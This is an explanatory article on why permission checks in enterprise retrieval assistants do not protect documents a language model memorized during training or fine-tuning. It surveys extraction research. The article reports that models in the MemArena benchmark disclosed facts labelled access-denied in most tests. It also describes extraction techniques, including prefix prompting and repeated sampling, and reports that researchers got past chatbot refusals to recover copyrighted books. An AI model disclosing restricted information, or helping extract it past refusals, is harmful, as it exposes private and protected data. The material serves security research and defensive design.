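# When a language model has memorized documents that retrieval permissions are meant to protect

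## What do document permissions control in a retrieval system?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. It computes this from its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the model on a large body of writing. On its own, a model can draw only on what training left in the weights, so it can't report the terms of a contract that a company signed last week. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can supply such information. When someone asks a question, software searches a collection of documents and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The whole input, including the developer's instructions, the passages, any earlier conversation and the question, is called the context.

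Many organisations run RAG over their internal files, some of which are usually open only to certain people. Systems such as SharePoint and Google Workspace keep an access control list (ACL) of the users and groups allowed to read each document. A document is restricted if some of the assistant's users are not allowed to read it. Those users are uncleared for that document, and the rest are cleared.

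*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, describes a hypothetical employee, Bob, who works outside human resources and has no right to read the company's compensation policies. His situation is ordinary, and he is a convenient example to follow through the system.

### One question, step by step

Suppose Bob asks the company assistant for the pay range of a senior analyst. Software has already collected the company's files, split them into passages, and computed an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software stored the passages and their embeddings in a database, along with who may read each source document.

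When the question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too and looks for the nearest passages. The pay policy is probably the closest match in the building. That is the difficulty Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, start from: search engines rank by relevance, and relevance has no connection with permission. They write the set of passages a secure system may use roughly like this:

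{ d in D : relevance(q, d) > t, and u may read d }

Here D is the whole collection, d is a document in it, q is the question, u is the user and t is the relevance cut-off. Ordinary search applies only the relevance condition, and the ACL check adds the condition on u. For Bob, the check excludes the pay policy but allows, say, a handbook page about job titles. The system adds that page to the context with his question, and the model replies that it found nothing about pay.

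A retrieval system can check permissions after the search or before it. In post-filtering, the system fetches candidate documents, then removes any the user may not read. OpenFGA, an open-source permission service, has a guide that gives the example of a search returning three documents for a user named Carl, who may read only one of them, a roadmap. The system drops the other two before anything reaches the model. In pre-filtering, the system first lists every document Carl may read, then searches only those. The guide recommends pre-filtering when a user can open relatively few documents, because the system has to send the whole list to the database.

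Post-filtering can keep users from finding passages they are allowed to read, even when it leaks nothing. If the top candidates all belong to other departments, the check discards them and the user gets no results. Arceo and Narsing measured this effect in a test system that fetched five times as many candidates as it needed. They tracked recall, the share of relevant permitted passages that reached the top five results. Recall was 1.000 with 100 passages in the collection, 0.100 with 1,000, and 0.002 with 50,000. OpenFGA's advice to fetch two or three times the target number therefore suits small collections, or ones where most people may read most things. For large collections, the practical answer is a database that applies the permission rule during the search.

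### How well the check works

The permission check works very well at keeping forbidden passages out of search results. Arceo and Narsing built a collection of 300 synthetic documents for finance, engineering and legal tenants (groups that share one system but should not see each other's files). They sent 300 queries in which a user from one group asked about another's material. Without the check, 98 to 100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. They also tried 90 prompts written to trick the assistant, for example by impersonating an administrator, and the check still let no forbidden passages through. A prompt's wording affects which passages the search ranks highest, but the check applies the user's permissions whatever the prompt contains. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a process that took several seconds.

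*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two designs for filtering search results by tenant, using 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. In the first, application code filtered the results, while in the second, the PostgreSQL database did the filtering within a single query. Over 1,000 queries, leakage between tenants fell from 0.2%, or two queries, with the first design to zero with the second. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, cites this result. The 0.2% came from a simulation of the bugs programmers make in filtering code, so it depends on which bugs were simulated and doesn't estimate how often real systems leak. The zero is more reliable, though it follows partly from how the second design works. Even that design could leak if a careless programmer left out the tenant condition, which the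 paper's sample query includes in its own text. PostgreSQL can instead attach the rule to the table, so that it applies to every query.

Liu and colleagues also report a study in which post-filtering, or fetching passages first and checking permissions afterwards, exposed unauthorised text on 86.1% of its base queries. Arceo and Narsing found no leakage from post-filtering. The two studies probably differ in what happened between the fetch and the check. Post-filtering is safe only if the check finishes before any passage reaches the model's context or another component.

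Leaving the decision to the model is much worse than withholding the passage, because protection then depends on the model's obedience. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants that run on a user's own device, gave five models a protected fact together with a label denying access to it. The models disclosed the fact in 71 to 99% of these tests, and adding the label made no statistically detectable difference to their scores. These were open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems, and a better model may obey more often.

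The check also depends on complete permission labels. When Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels in a test collection and let the system treat a missing label as consent, verbatim copying of protected text came back at rates of 9.4 to 12.5%. Checking each document separately also can't prevent inference across several of them, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. Bob might combine a permitted budget table with a permitted staff list and calculate the pay range. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that when a database runs a query over all records and removes the forbidden ones afterwards, an attacker can piece together hidden records from response times and relevance scores.

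All of these are faults in the route that runs through the context, and engineers have remedies for most of them.

### The route through the weights

In a version of the example with one fact changed, Bob's company fine-tuned the assistant's model some months ago, meaning it trained an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The texts were internal files, including the pay policy.

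Bob asks the same question. The search finds the policy, the ACL check blocks it, and the context again contains only the handbook page on job titles. An auditor reading the log would find every step correct. The model then gives the policy's pay range for a senior analyst, because fine-tuning has made those figures the likely continuation of a question like Bob's.

The notation in Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay by a computer scientist and a law professor, helps to show why the ACL has no purchase here. They describe a language model as a function:

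f_θ : V^j → P(V)

The model is a function with weights θ that takes a sequence of j tokens and returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary V that might come next. A sampling rule picks one, software adds it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. An ACL check needs a user and a document as inputs, but this function takes only tokens. The weights are the same whether Bob or the head of human resources is typing. A developer can add Bob's name and job title to the context, but that only adds tokens, and the model may or may not restrict its answer as a permission rule would.

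Parametric memory is what a model can reproduce or state from its weights alone. Arceo and Narsing state that their design protects the building of the context but not parametric memory. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also excludes purely parametric memorization from the 135 works it reviews, on the reasonable ground that it does not depend on external documents. So a vendor who reports zero leakage between tenants may be right about retrieval but have no evidence about what the model has memorized.

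### How a document gets into the weights

Models are trained in several stages, often by different organisations. A developer first pre-trains the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it scraped from the web. That collection could include a company's pay policy, if somebody once posted it publicly, or a publisher's articles, including ones that readers normally pay for. Some developers then continue training on the literature of one field, such as law or medicine, and a firm may do the same with its whole archive.

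Bob's case involves fine-tuning on internal files. Bhatt and colleagues explain that fine-tuning teaches the model a company's vocabulary, templates and habits, and can shorten the context each question needs. They say it also removes the barriers between departments, because text from every department ends up in one set of weights that everybody queries. They propose giving such a model only to people who are allowed to read everything in its training set.

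Conversation logs are an easily overlooked way for protected documents to enter training data. Suppose a manager who is allowed to read the pay policy asks the assistant about pay. The system correctly retrieves the policy, and the assistant quotes it. If the company later trains the model on its conversation logs, perhaps to make the assistant more helpful, that quotation becomes training text. The model could then reveal the quoted text without retrieving the policy, so retrieval permissions would not control who sees it, even though nobody added the policy file to a training set.

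Content that a model never trained on cannot leak through its weights. If the company buys its model from a vendor, never trains it on internal text, and never published the policy, then Bob can get the policy only through retrieval, and the ACL check is the right defence. The model may still guess a plausible pay range from what it has learned about analysts in general, and the guess may even be correct. If the model trained on an email containing half the policy, however, it has trained on that half, even if the policy file itself was not in the training data.

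### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Researchers and lawyers use "memorization", "regurgitation" and "extraction" loosely. By Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible, by any means, to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. A model regurgitates when it outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation that a user set out to cause. If Bob innocently asks about pay and receives two paragraphs of the policy word for word, the model has regurgitated them. If he suspects the model has memorized the policy and types its opening sentence to get the rest, he has extracted it.

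Memorization is a property of the trained model, whether or not anyone prompts for the memorized text. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which permanently withholds one page in ten from its search previews but still stores the full scans in its database. Likewise, an output filter or a limit on prompt length can keep memorized text from reaching a user without changing the model's weights.

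Cooper and Grimmelmann's main example is an image model that, given only a woman's name, produced a near-copy of one particular photograph of her from its training set. The name didn't contain the photograph's details, so they must have been in the model's weights. As Cooper and Grimmelmann put it, "There is nowhere else it could be." Bob's one-line question contains no salary figures either. Some people disagree that the weights contain such material. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could find a newspaper article in a toothpick, given a sufficiently elaborate way of measuring and translating it, meaning that the content comes from the prompt. This objection has some force when the prompt includes several paragraphs of the article, but much less when the prompt is short. How much text real models reproduce varies widely with the model and the prompt, and courts will have to decide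 whether weights that hold such text legally count as a copy.

For document permissions, though, the definition is too narrow because it covers only near-exact copies, and Bob can learn protected information without one. Bhatt and colleagues stress that a fine-tuned model can disclose a policy in paraphrase without having memorized its wording. An answer that gives Bob the right salary band in different words still reveals what the ACL was meant to keep from him. Liu and colleagues show, in a test on retrieved passages, that blocking copied wording can leave the content exposed. They added a filter that deleted any run of eight words matching the protected source, and copying of 20-token stretches fell to zero. An attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. After a single question the figure was 3.3%,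 so a quick test would have made the filter look effective. The experiment does not measure leakage from model weights, but anyone who checks a fine-tuned model only for verbatim text similarly risks missing facts disclosed in other words.

An even smaller leak reveals only that a document exists. Membership inference uses a system's behaviour to judge whether a given text was in its training data or its document store. Xu and colleagues describe attacks on document stores that use questions whose answers depend on whether a particular file is present, and Bhatt and colleagues list the corresponding attacks on training data. This hardly matters for a pay policy, which everyone assumes the company has, but the existence of a plan to close an office, or of an investigation into a named employee, may be the most sensitive thing about it.

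## How much text can be recovered from a trained model?

Getting a document's wording out of a model is harder than learning that the document exists. To measure how often it works, researchers have a standard test. They take a 100-token passage known to be in the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix), and check whether it returns the next 50 (the suffix) exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 English words. To test the pay policy, someone would type in a sentence or two and check whether the model returned the next sentence or two word for word.

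The test normally uses greedy decoding, in which the software chooses the model's most likely token at every step. This takes little compute and gives one yes or no per passage, because the same prefix always produces the same answer. But it misses a good deal of memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open research model with 12 billion parameters. The model's top choice matched the real text for the first 36 tokens of the suffix. The next real token was its second choice, so greedy decoding chose a different one, the rest of the answer diverged from the passage, and the test recorded a failure. If the software had taken the second choice at that one point, every remaining token of the real text would have been the top choice.

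Most chatbots pick each token at random, favouring the likelier ones, rather than decoding greedily, so the same question can get different answers. When Hayes and colleagues sampled from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, Pythia 12B had a 16.2% chance of returning the passage exactly. A user who kept trying would need about six attempts on average.

### How the odds grow with repeated attempts

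The probability that one sample returns the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

q = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the correct first token after the prefix, p₂ the probability it gives to the correct second token after that, and so on. Researchers can get all fifty numbers by running the model once over the known text, without sampling anything. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, q is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so even a q of 1% means the model is close to certain at nearly every step.

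One sample misses the text with probability 1 − q, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. So the chance of getting the text at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.01, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and a hundred attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.9 and solving for n gives log(0.1) / log(0.99), or 229.1, so a 90% chance of success takes 230 attempts. A patient employee could probably make that many in a day or two, and a short script could do it in minutes unless the system limits how often one person may ask.

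Hayes and colleagues tried this on 10,000 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, which is in Pythia's training data. Of the data used in this research, the archive is the closest to a company's internal files. Under the greedy test, Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of the emails and Pythia 12B completed 3.07%. With repeated sampling and no practical limit on attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B under the greedy test, but less under repeated sampling.

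However, the greedy rate can overstate how much text a user who asks only once or twice would recover. Hayes and colleagues found that a user of Pythia 2.8B would need more than 169 attempts per email before the share of emails with a 99.9% chance of appearing matched the greedy rate. Limits on repeated queries are therefore worthwhile.

Exact matching also misses text that a model returns with small changes. If a model returns a paragraph of the pay policy with one comma out of place, the test counts a failure even though Bob can read the paragraph. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) counted a suffix as extracted if it was within five token edits of the original. They tested passages from Wikipedia on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers publish its training data. The greedy test with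 exact matching found 0.61% of passages. Counting any passage with at least a 0.1% chance of being returned exactly raised that to 1.42%, and allowing these edits raised it to 2.57%, about four times the first figure. The undercount was worse for larger models. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed only when the researchers allowed edits, and 1,289 of those had no chance of being returned exactly. Some of the differences were as small as a space after a dash.

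### Memory or a good guess?

A model can also finish a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. Almost any capable model will complete "Please do not hesitate to contact" without having memorized a particular letter. To find out how often this happens, researchers need text that resembles the training data but that the model cannot have seen.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been guesswork. When it had to produce 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a supposedly unseen passage that turned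 out to have been in the training data. A 50-token match is therefore good evidence of memorization, but a ten-token match is not. This makes leaks from restricted documents hard to confirm, because the secret is often much shorter than ten tokens. If a model outputs a correct salary, a tester would need to compare its success on similar salaries that were not in the training data to tell whether it had memorized the figure or guessed it.

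Boilerplate makes extraction results hard to interpret, even when a model reproduces a full-length passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers found 1,000 passages that a small OLMo model had memorized, many of them software licences and other standard text, and removed every exact copy from the training data. A model trained without those copies still completed a significant fraction of the passages. One reading is that extraction proves little about what was in the training data, but Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that removing exact copies leaves near-copies behind, and that a model which has seen a licence with a different year has, for practical purposes, seen the licence. Their reply is persuasive for licences. It also means that if a company gets a model to reproduce the confidentiality notice from one of its contracts, it has learned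 nothing about that contract, since the same notice is probably on all the others.

### What makes a model memorize more

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reviews the early results, which date from 2021–2023. Memorization grew roughly with the logarithm of model size. It grew faster than in proportion to the number of copies of a text in the training data, and models seldom memorized text with few duplicates. The chance of verbatim reproduction rose by orders of magnitude as sequences lengthened from 50 to 950 tokens. The models studied are small and old by now, but later measurements have mostly shown the same trends.

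*How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) reports extracting 45.5% of a test set from the 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2, a code-writing model, and 38.9% from the 3-billion-parameter version. These rates are far higher than those for Wikipedia or email, and the type of text explains much of the difference. The researchers recovered up to 80% of "data carriers" (code that mainly holds data) and 75% of licences, but only 30% of ordinary code and documentation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and found that exact extraction from the smaller model was too rare for a stable comparison.

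Larger models can hold more text and, more surprisingly, need fewer repetitions to memorize the same text. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found that this was true even for random strings of ones and zeros, which have no grammar or meaning for a model to exploit. Partway through training, the researchers replaced every string with a new one. Accuracy fell to chance, but the model then learned the new strings much faster than it had learned the first set, so practice had made it better at memorizing. The largest of their simplest models learned some new strings after a single presentation. Each string held only 100 bits, far less than a page of prose, and the researchers counted 90% accuracy as memorized, but the result still makes it hard to promise that one exposure is always harmless.

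How well a model memorizes a text depends on how often the text appears relative to the rest of the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in that one was also trained on inserted texts, such as book passages and invented biographies. They chose at random which texts to insert and how often, from zero to 256 times, to separate the effect of repetition from that of a text being easy to learn. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. A password that appeared once in the smaller dataset left a stronger trace than the same password in the larger one. Models could also forget inserted texts that appeared only early in training. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) offers an explanation for the weaker trace in the larger dataset: a model has a roughly fixed capacity for memorizing,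 so it retains less of each text as the number of texts grows.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes work showing that models can memorize text by combining passages that only partly overlap. Counting exact duplicates of a file in a training set therefore underestimates the model's exposure to the file's contents.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that a longer prefix brings out more of what a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50 tokens at a time, and nearly 80% when given 800. On a novel that came out after the model's training, the figure stayed at zero for every prefix length, apart from the copyright notice, so the increase was not because 800 tokens of context make any continuation easy to guess.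 A low score with short prefixes may therefore reflect the length of the prompt more than how much the model has memorized.

### Books in open-weight models

*Beloved* was one of 200 books in that study, which covered 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. All of them came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers, including Meta, used for training. The researchers picked half the sample at random. For the other half, they chose popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

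Cooper, Lemley and colleagues went through each book from start to finish, whereas earlier studies had mostly sampled passages from a whole collection and reported an average. They took a 100-token window, computed the probability that the model would produce the second half (the suffix) when given the first, then moved ten characters along and repeated the process. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 windows. They counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, and they defined coverage as the share of the book's characters that fell inside at least one extracted suffix.

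Coverage was very low for most books and most models, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows coverage at stricter cut-offs for the Harry Potter book and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued.

| Model | Book | Suffix probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
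|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on both books. The two Llama models in the table are close in size, yet the newer one memorized far more of *Harry Potter*, so something in how Meta trained it must have mattered. Bigger models memorize more on average, but a particular work can be an exception. At the 50% cut-off, the smaller Pythia memorized more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did. Models of similar size from different companies also differed in how much they memorized. Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The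 Alchemist*, compared with roughly 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B.

A customer can learn very little about any one document from a vendor's low average extraction rate. Llama 3.1 70B's rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, yet the model had memorized essentially all of *1984*.

Every window starts with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not by itself mean that someone without the book could generate it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one run. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening of the first chapter, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. Their only other help was to add the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. They got nearly the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They present the book as an extreme case, unlike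 most of the others they tried.

More often, a model has memorized text that nobody could extract by ordinary sampling. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* measures the difference between memorized and extractable text for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, again with Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, the researchers used a newer Brown book that the model had never seen, and took the highest probability of any passage in it as the limit of what guessing could achieve. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book was likely to come back word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% with small edits allowed. The least likely memorized passages had a probability of 10⁻²¹, so extracting one at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

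For someone like Bob, who can only type questions, the 12.3% is closer to the relevant figure. Someone who has the model's weights can use better search methods than repeated sampling, and some of these reach low-probability text with about as much computation as generating 20 samples. A company that hands out copies of a fine-tuned model should probably pay more attention to the 68.5%.

### Books in commercial chatbots

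Commercial systems are harder to test because their developers train them to converse and to refuse requests for copyrighted text, filter their output, and withhold token probabilities. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, and mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily.

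The researchers first gave the system the opening sentence or so of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the real text, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the system refused, indicated that the book had ended or used up the budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request, but the researchers had to circumvent refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

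A generated book is never a perfect copy, so the score, near-verbatim recall, has to tolerate small errors without counting chance matches. Software first finds all the stretches of words that the book and the output share in the same order. It joins neighbouring stretches when only a few words separate them, then discards any block with fewer than 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words in the remaining blocks divided by the number of words in the book. Text that comes out in the wrong order may not count, and paraphrase doesn't count at all, so the score tends to underestimate how much of the book was recovered.

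The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* near-verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% (about 3,200 words) from GPT-4.1. The Claude run cost about $120 and the Gemini run $2.44. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% of the text or less. The opening request failed on all four systems for one of the thirteen books, *The Duchess War*, and for a July 2025 novel that the researchers included because no system could have trained on it.

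These percentages can't be used to rank the four companies, because each comes from a single run and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each system. GPT-4.1's low score is due in large part to refusals, which began at the end of the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text.

All four models now have successors, whose training data and filters have probably changed, so the numbers may not apply to them. The 2026 measurements on OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 refine the methods, but those models are no newer than the original four. The results still show that refusals and filters at four large companies failed to keep memorized text from determined users. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about this in September 2025, and three months later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

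### From famous books to restricted files

*Harry Potter* is close to the worst case for memorization because, besides the book itself, web training data contains many quotations, excerpts and pirated copies. In the 200-book study, even models that had memorized little else of *Beloved* reproduced two regions containing famous quotations, which the researchers confirmed are widely duplicated online. Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete the well-known quotations in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates but nothing else in it. By contrast, if a pay policy appeared only once, on an obscure web page, among the trillions of tokens a large model trained on, the evidence on duplication and dilution suggests that the model probably can't recite it.

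Researchers call a text k-eidetic memorized if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) points out that low values of k are the ones that matter for privacy, since a name and phone number from a single document are more sensitive than a phrase from thousands. The paper's benchmark consists entirely of sequences that occur once in the training data.

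Office files also seldom exist in only one copy. A pay policy goes through drafts, gets a new version every year, and turns up in attachments and in emails that quote it. A company that trains on its whole archive may show the model dozens of overlapping copies of a document that its file system lists once. The company would also train on far less text than a web-scale developer, and *Hubble*'s result about the password suggests that the model would memorize each sensitive item more strongly as a result.

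Tests with 50-token windows measure what is in the weights, and an attacker may need much less text than they use. The obvious objection to all of these tests is that a person who can type in the start of a restricted document already has the document. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues grant much of this for books. To recover a novel with 50-token windows, a reader would already need half of it and might need a thousand tries for each missing piece, so the method is impractical for piracy. But the *Harry Potter* run started from a few words, and the runs on commercial systems started from a sentence or so. Ahmed and colleagues also cite earlier work that got verbatim training text out of ChatGPT with prompts unrelated to that text.

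The objection is weaker still for office documents, where the prefix is often the harmless part. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the suffix was a phone number and the prefix was the text before it. Bob doesn't need access to the pay policy to type "The salary range for a senior analyst is". He may also have permission to read last year's version, a redacted copy, or the template that every company policy follows, without having permission to read the current figures.

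Bob's inability to check the answer does protect a weakly memorized document. He doesn't have the original, which a tester would compare with each output. With q = 0.01, his 230 attempts would probably include the right passage two or three times, among more than 220 wrong ones that may look just as plausible. In one *Gatsby* example in the beam-search paper, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of giving the exact text and a 14.8% chance of giving a slightly different version, so even the most common answer was inaccurate. If Bob is looking for a salary figure, the figure itself could be the part that differs. This protection is much weaker for phone or card numbers, which, as Hayes and colleagues note, an attacker can verify by other means. It also disappears as q rises, because Bob has good reason to believe a passage that comes back the same way nearly every time.

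## What does fine-tuning on restricted documents change?

Fine-tuning makes it much easier for Bob to extract the pay policy, because a company may fine-tune on only a few thousand documents and usually trains on each of them several times. Fine-tuning can also make the model reproduce text that it memorized in pretraining but no longer reproduced when asked, even if that text is unrelated to the company's documents.

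### What a model keeps from its fine-tuning set

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* includes an experiment close to Bob's situation. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on about 14,500 emails from the Enron archive, and placed among them 2,000 emails that contained a phone number. Half of these appeared once in the training set, and the rest two to five times. The researchers prompted the models with the text before each phone number and took the most likely continuation. They counted a continuation as a success only if every digit was right.

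| Numbers recovered, by copies in the training set | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

A single copy was enough for a third or more of the numbers. The paper gives no success rate for the same models before fine-tuning, and because the Enron archive is public, they may already have memorized some of the numbers. This earlier memorization probably accounts for only a small part of the result. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a test on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in gaps in a text instead of writing from left to right. Before the model was fine-tuned on Enron emails, all four extraction methods recovered almost nothing. After five passes over the emails, between 18 and 35% of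 each method's answers were correct.

If the pay policy appears once in the training set and the company makes five passes over the set, the model is trained on the policy five times, so counting copies alone understates the exposure. Stopping early would reduce the exposure, but it also works against the purpose of fine-tuning. Savine (2025), in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, worked with reports of drug side effects and found that models that predicted text better after fine-tuning had also memorized more of their training data.

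The phone-number experiment also shows that Bob's inability to check an answer protects the documents less than it seems to, because the model's confidence is a good guide to which answers are right. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one wrong number, the model gave the correct number the higher probability about 91% of the time. Without an interface that shows token probabilities, Bob could only go by how often an answer recurs.

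Bob could also use a redacted copy of the policy as a prompt. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on standard medical question sets could regenerate answer options that the researchers had removed from the questions.

### Do adapters leak less?

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Many companies instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights that they can attach or remove, because it costs much less. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If W₀ is one of the model's original tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves it alone and uses

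W = W₀ + αBA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the strength of the change. Training adjusts only B and A, which together hold r × (d + k) numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank r of 16, that is 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. It seems reasonable to expect so few numbers to hold less text.

In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) found that models copied far less of their training data when fine-tuned with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes on scientific papers from 2023, which GPT-2 could not have seen in pretraining, and made ten passes over the data. They then had each model write 1,000 texts, prompted only with a start-of-document marker, and checked them with plagiarism-detection software. With full fine-tuning, copying rose with model size and with the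 number of duplicates. When each paper appeared 20 times in the training set, the software found paraphrased plagiarism at a rate above 50%. With LoRA, the rates for verbatim copying, paraphrase and borrowed ideas all stayed near zero, even for the largest model and the most duplicated data.

Wang and Li also tried a looser measure, comparing the embedding of each generated text with those of the training texts. A similarity of 0.8 usually means two texts have much the same content. After full fine-tuning with five or more copies of each paper, some outputs scored close to 1. Even with 20 copies, most outputs from the LoRA models scored around 0.4 to 0.5.

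The phone-number experiment also used LoRA, but it recovered up to 94% of its targets. The difference is most likely due to the prompt. Wang and Li's models generated text without a set topic, and a thousand such texts may never touch on a given document. The phone-number researchers typed the exact words that preceded the secret. (They also used newer models and needed only a short string of digits, which is easier to get right than a paragraph.) Bob knows what he is looking for, so his attempt resembles the phone-number experiment. Wang and Li's evidence supports the claim that a LoRA model seldom reproduces its training text unprompted, which is narrower than their suggestion that LoRA could protect privacy.

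Training settings also strongly affect how much an adapter memorizes. Savine found more memorization at higher ranks, though each increase in rank added less than the one before. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) tested a defence on a LoRA model deliberately trained to leak. At first the researchers joined short training examples into sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, and the model memorized too little for the test. When they trained on the examples separately, in sequences of 25 tokens, 20 passes produced substantial memorization. If a company trains on thousands of short records, such as names with staff numbers, its exposure could depend heavily on whether its engineers joined them, a choice they probably made for speed.

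### Details that surface later

Companies usually fine-tune more than once because new documents keep arriving. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tracked what a model could reproduce during training. They put email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and checked that the original model did not already produce them. They saved a copy of their main model, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), after every tenth of the training and prompted each copy with 25,000 random snippets of web text.

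The first copy of the model saved after training on the addresses reproduced some of them. Later copies reproduced others after the model had trained on more text, even though that text did not contain them. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization, and in their experiments it accounted for up to a third of the memorized addresses. It happened mostly because the later text shared fragments with the addresses, such as a first name. When they removed the later text that contained the same names as 177 of these addresses and trained again, the model reproduced only ten of them. A batch of emails about one John can therefore expose the address of another John from an earlier batch.

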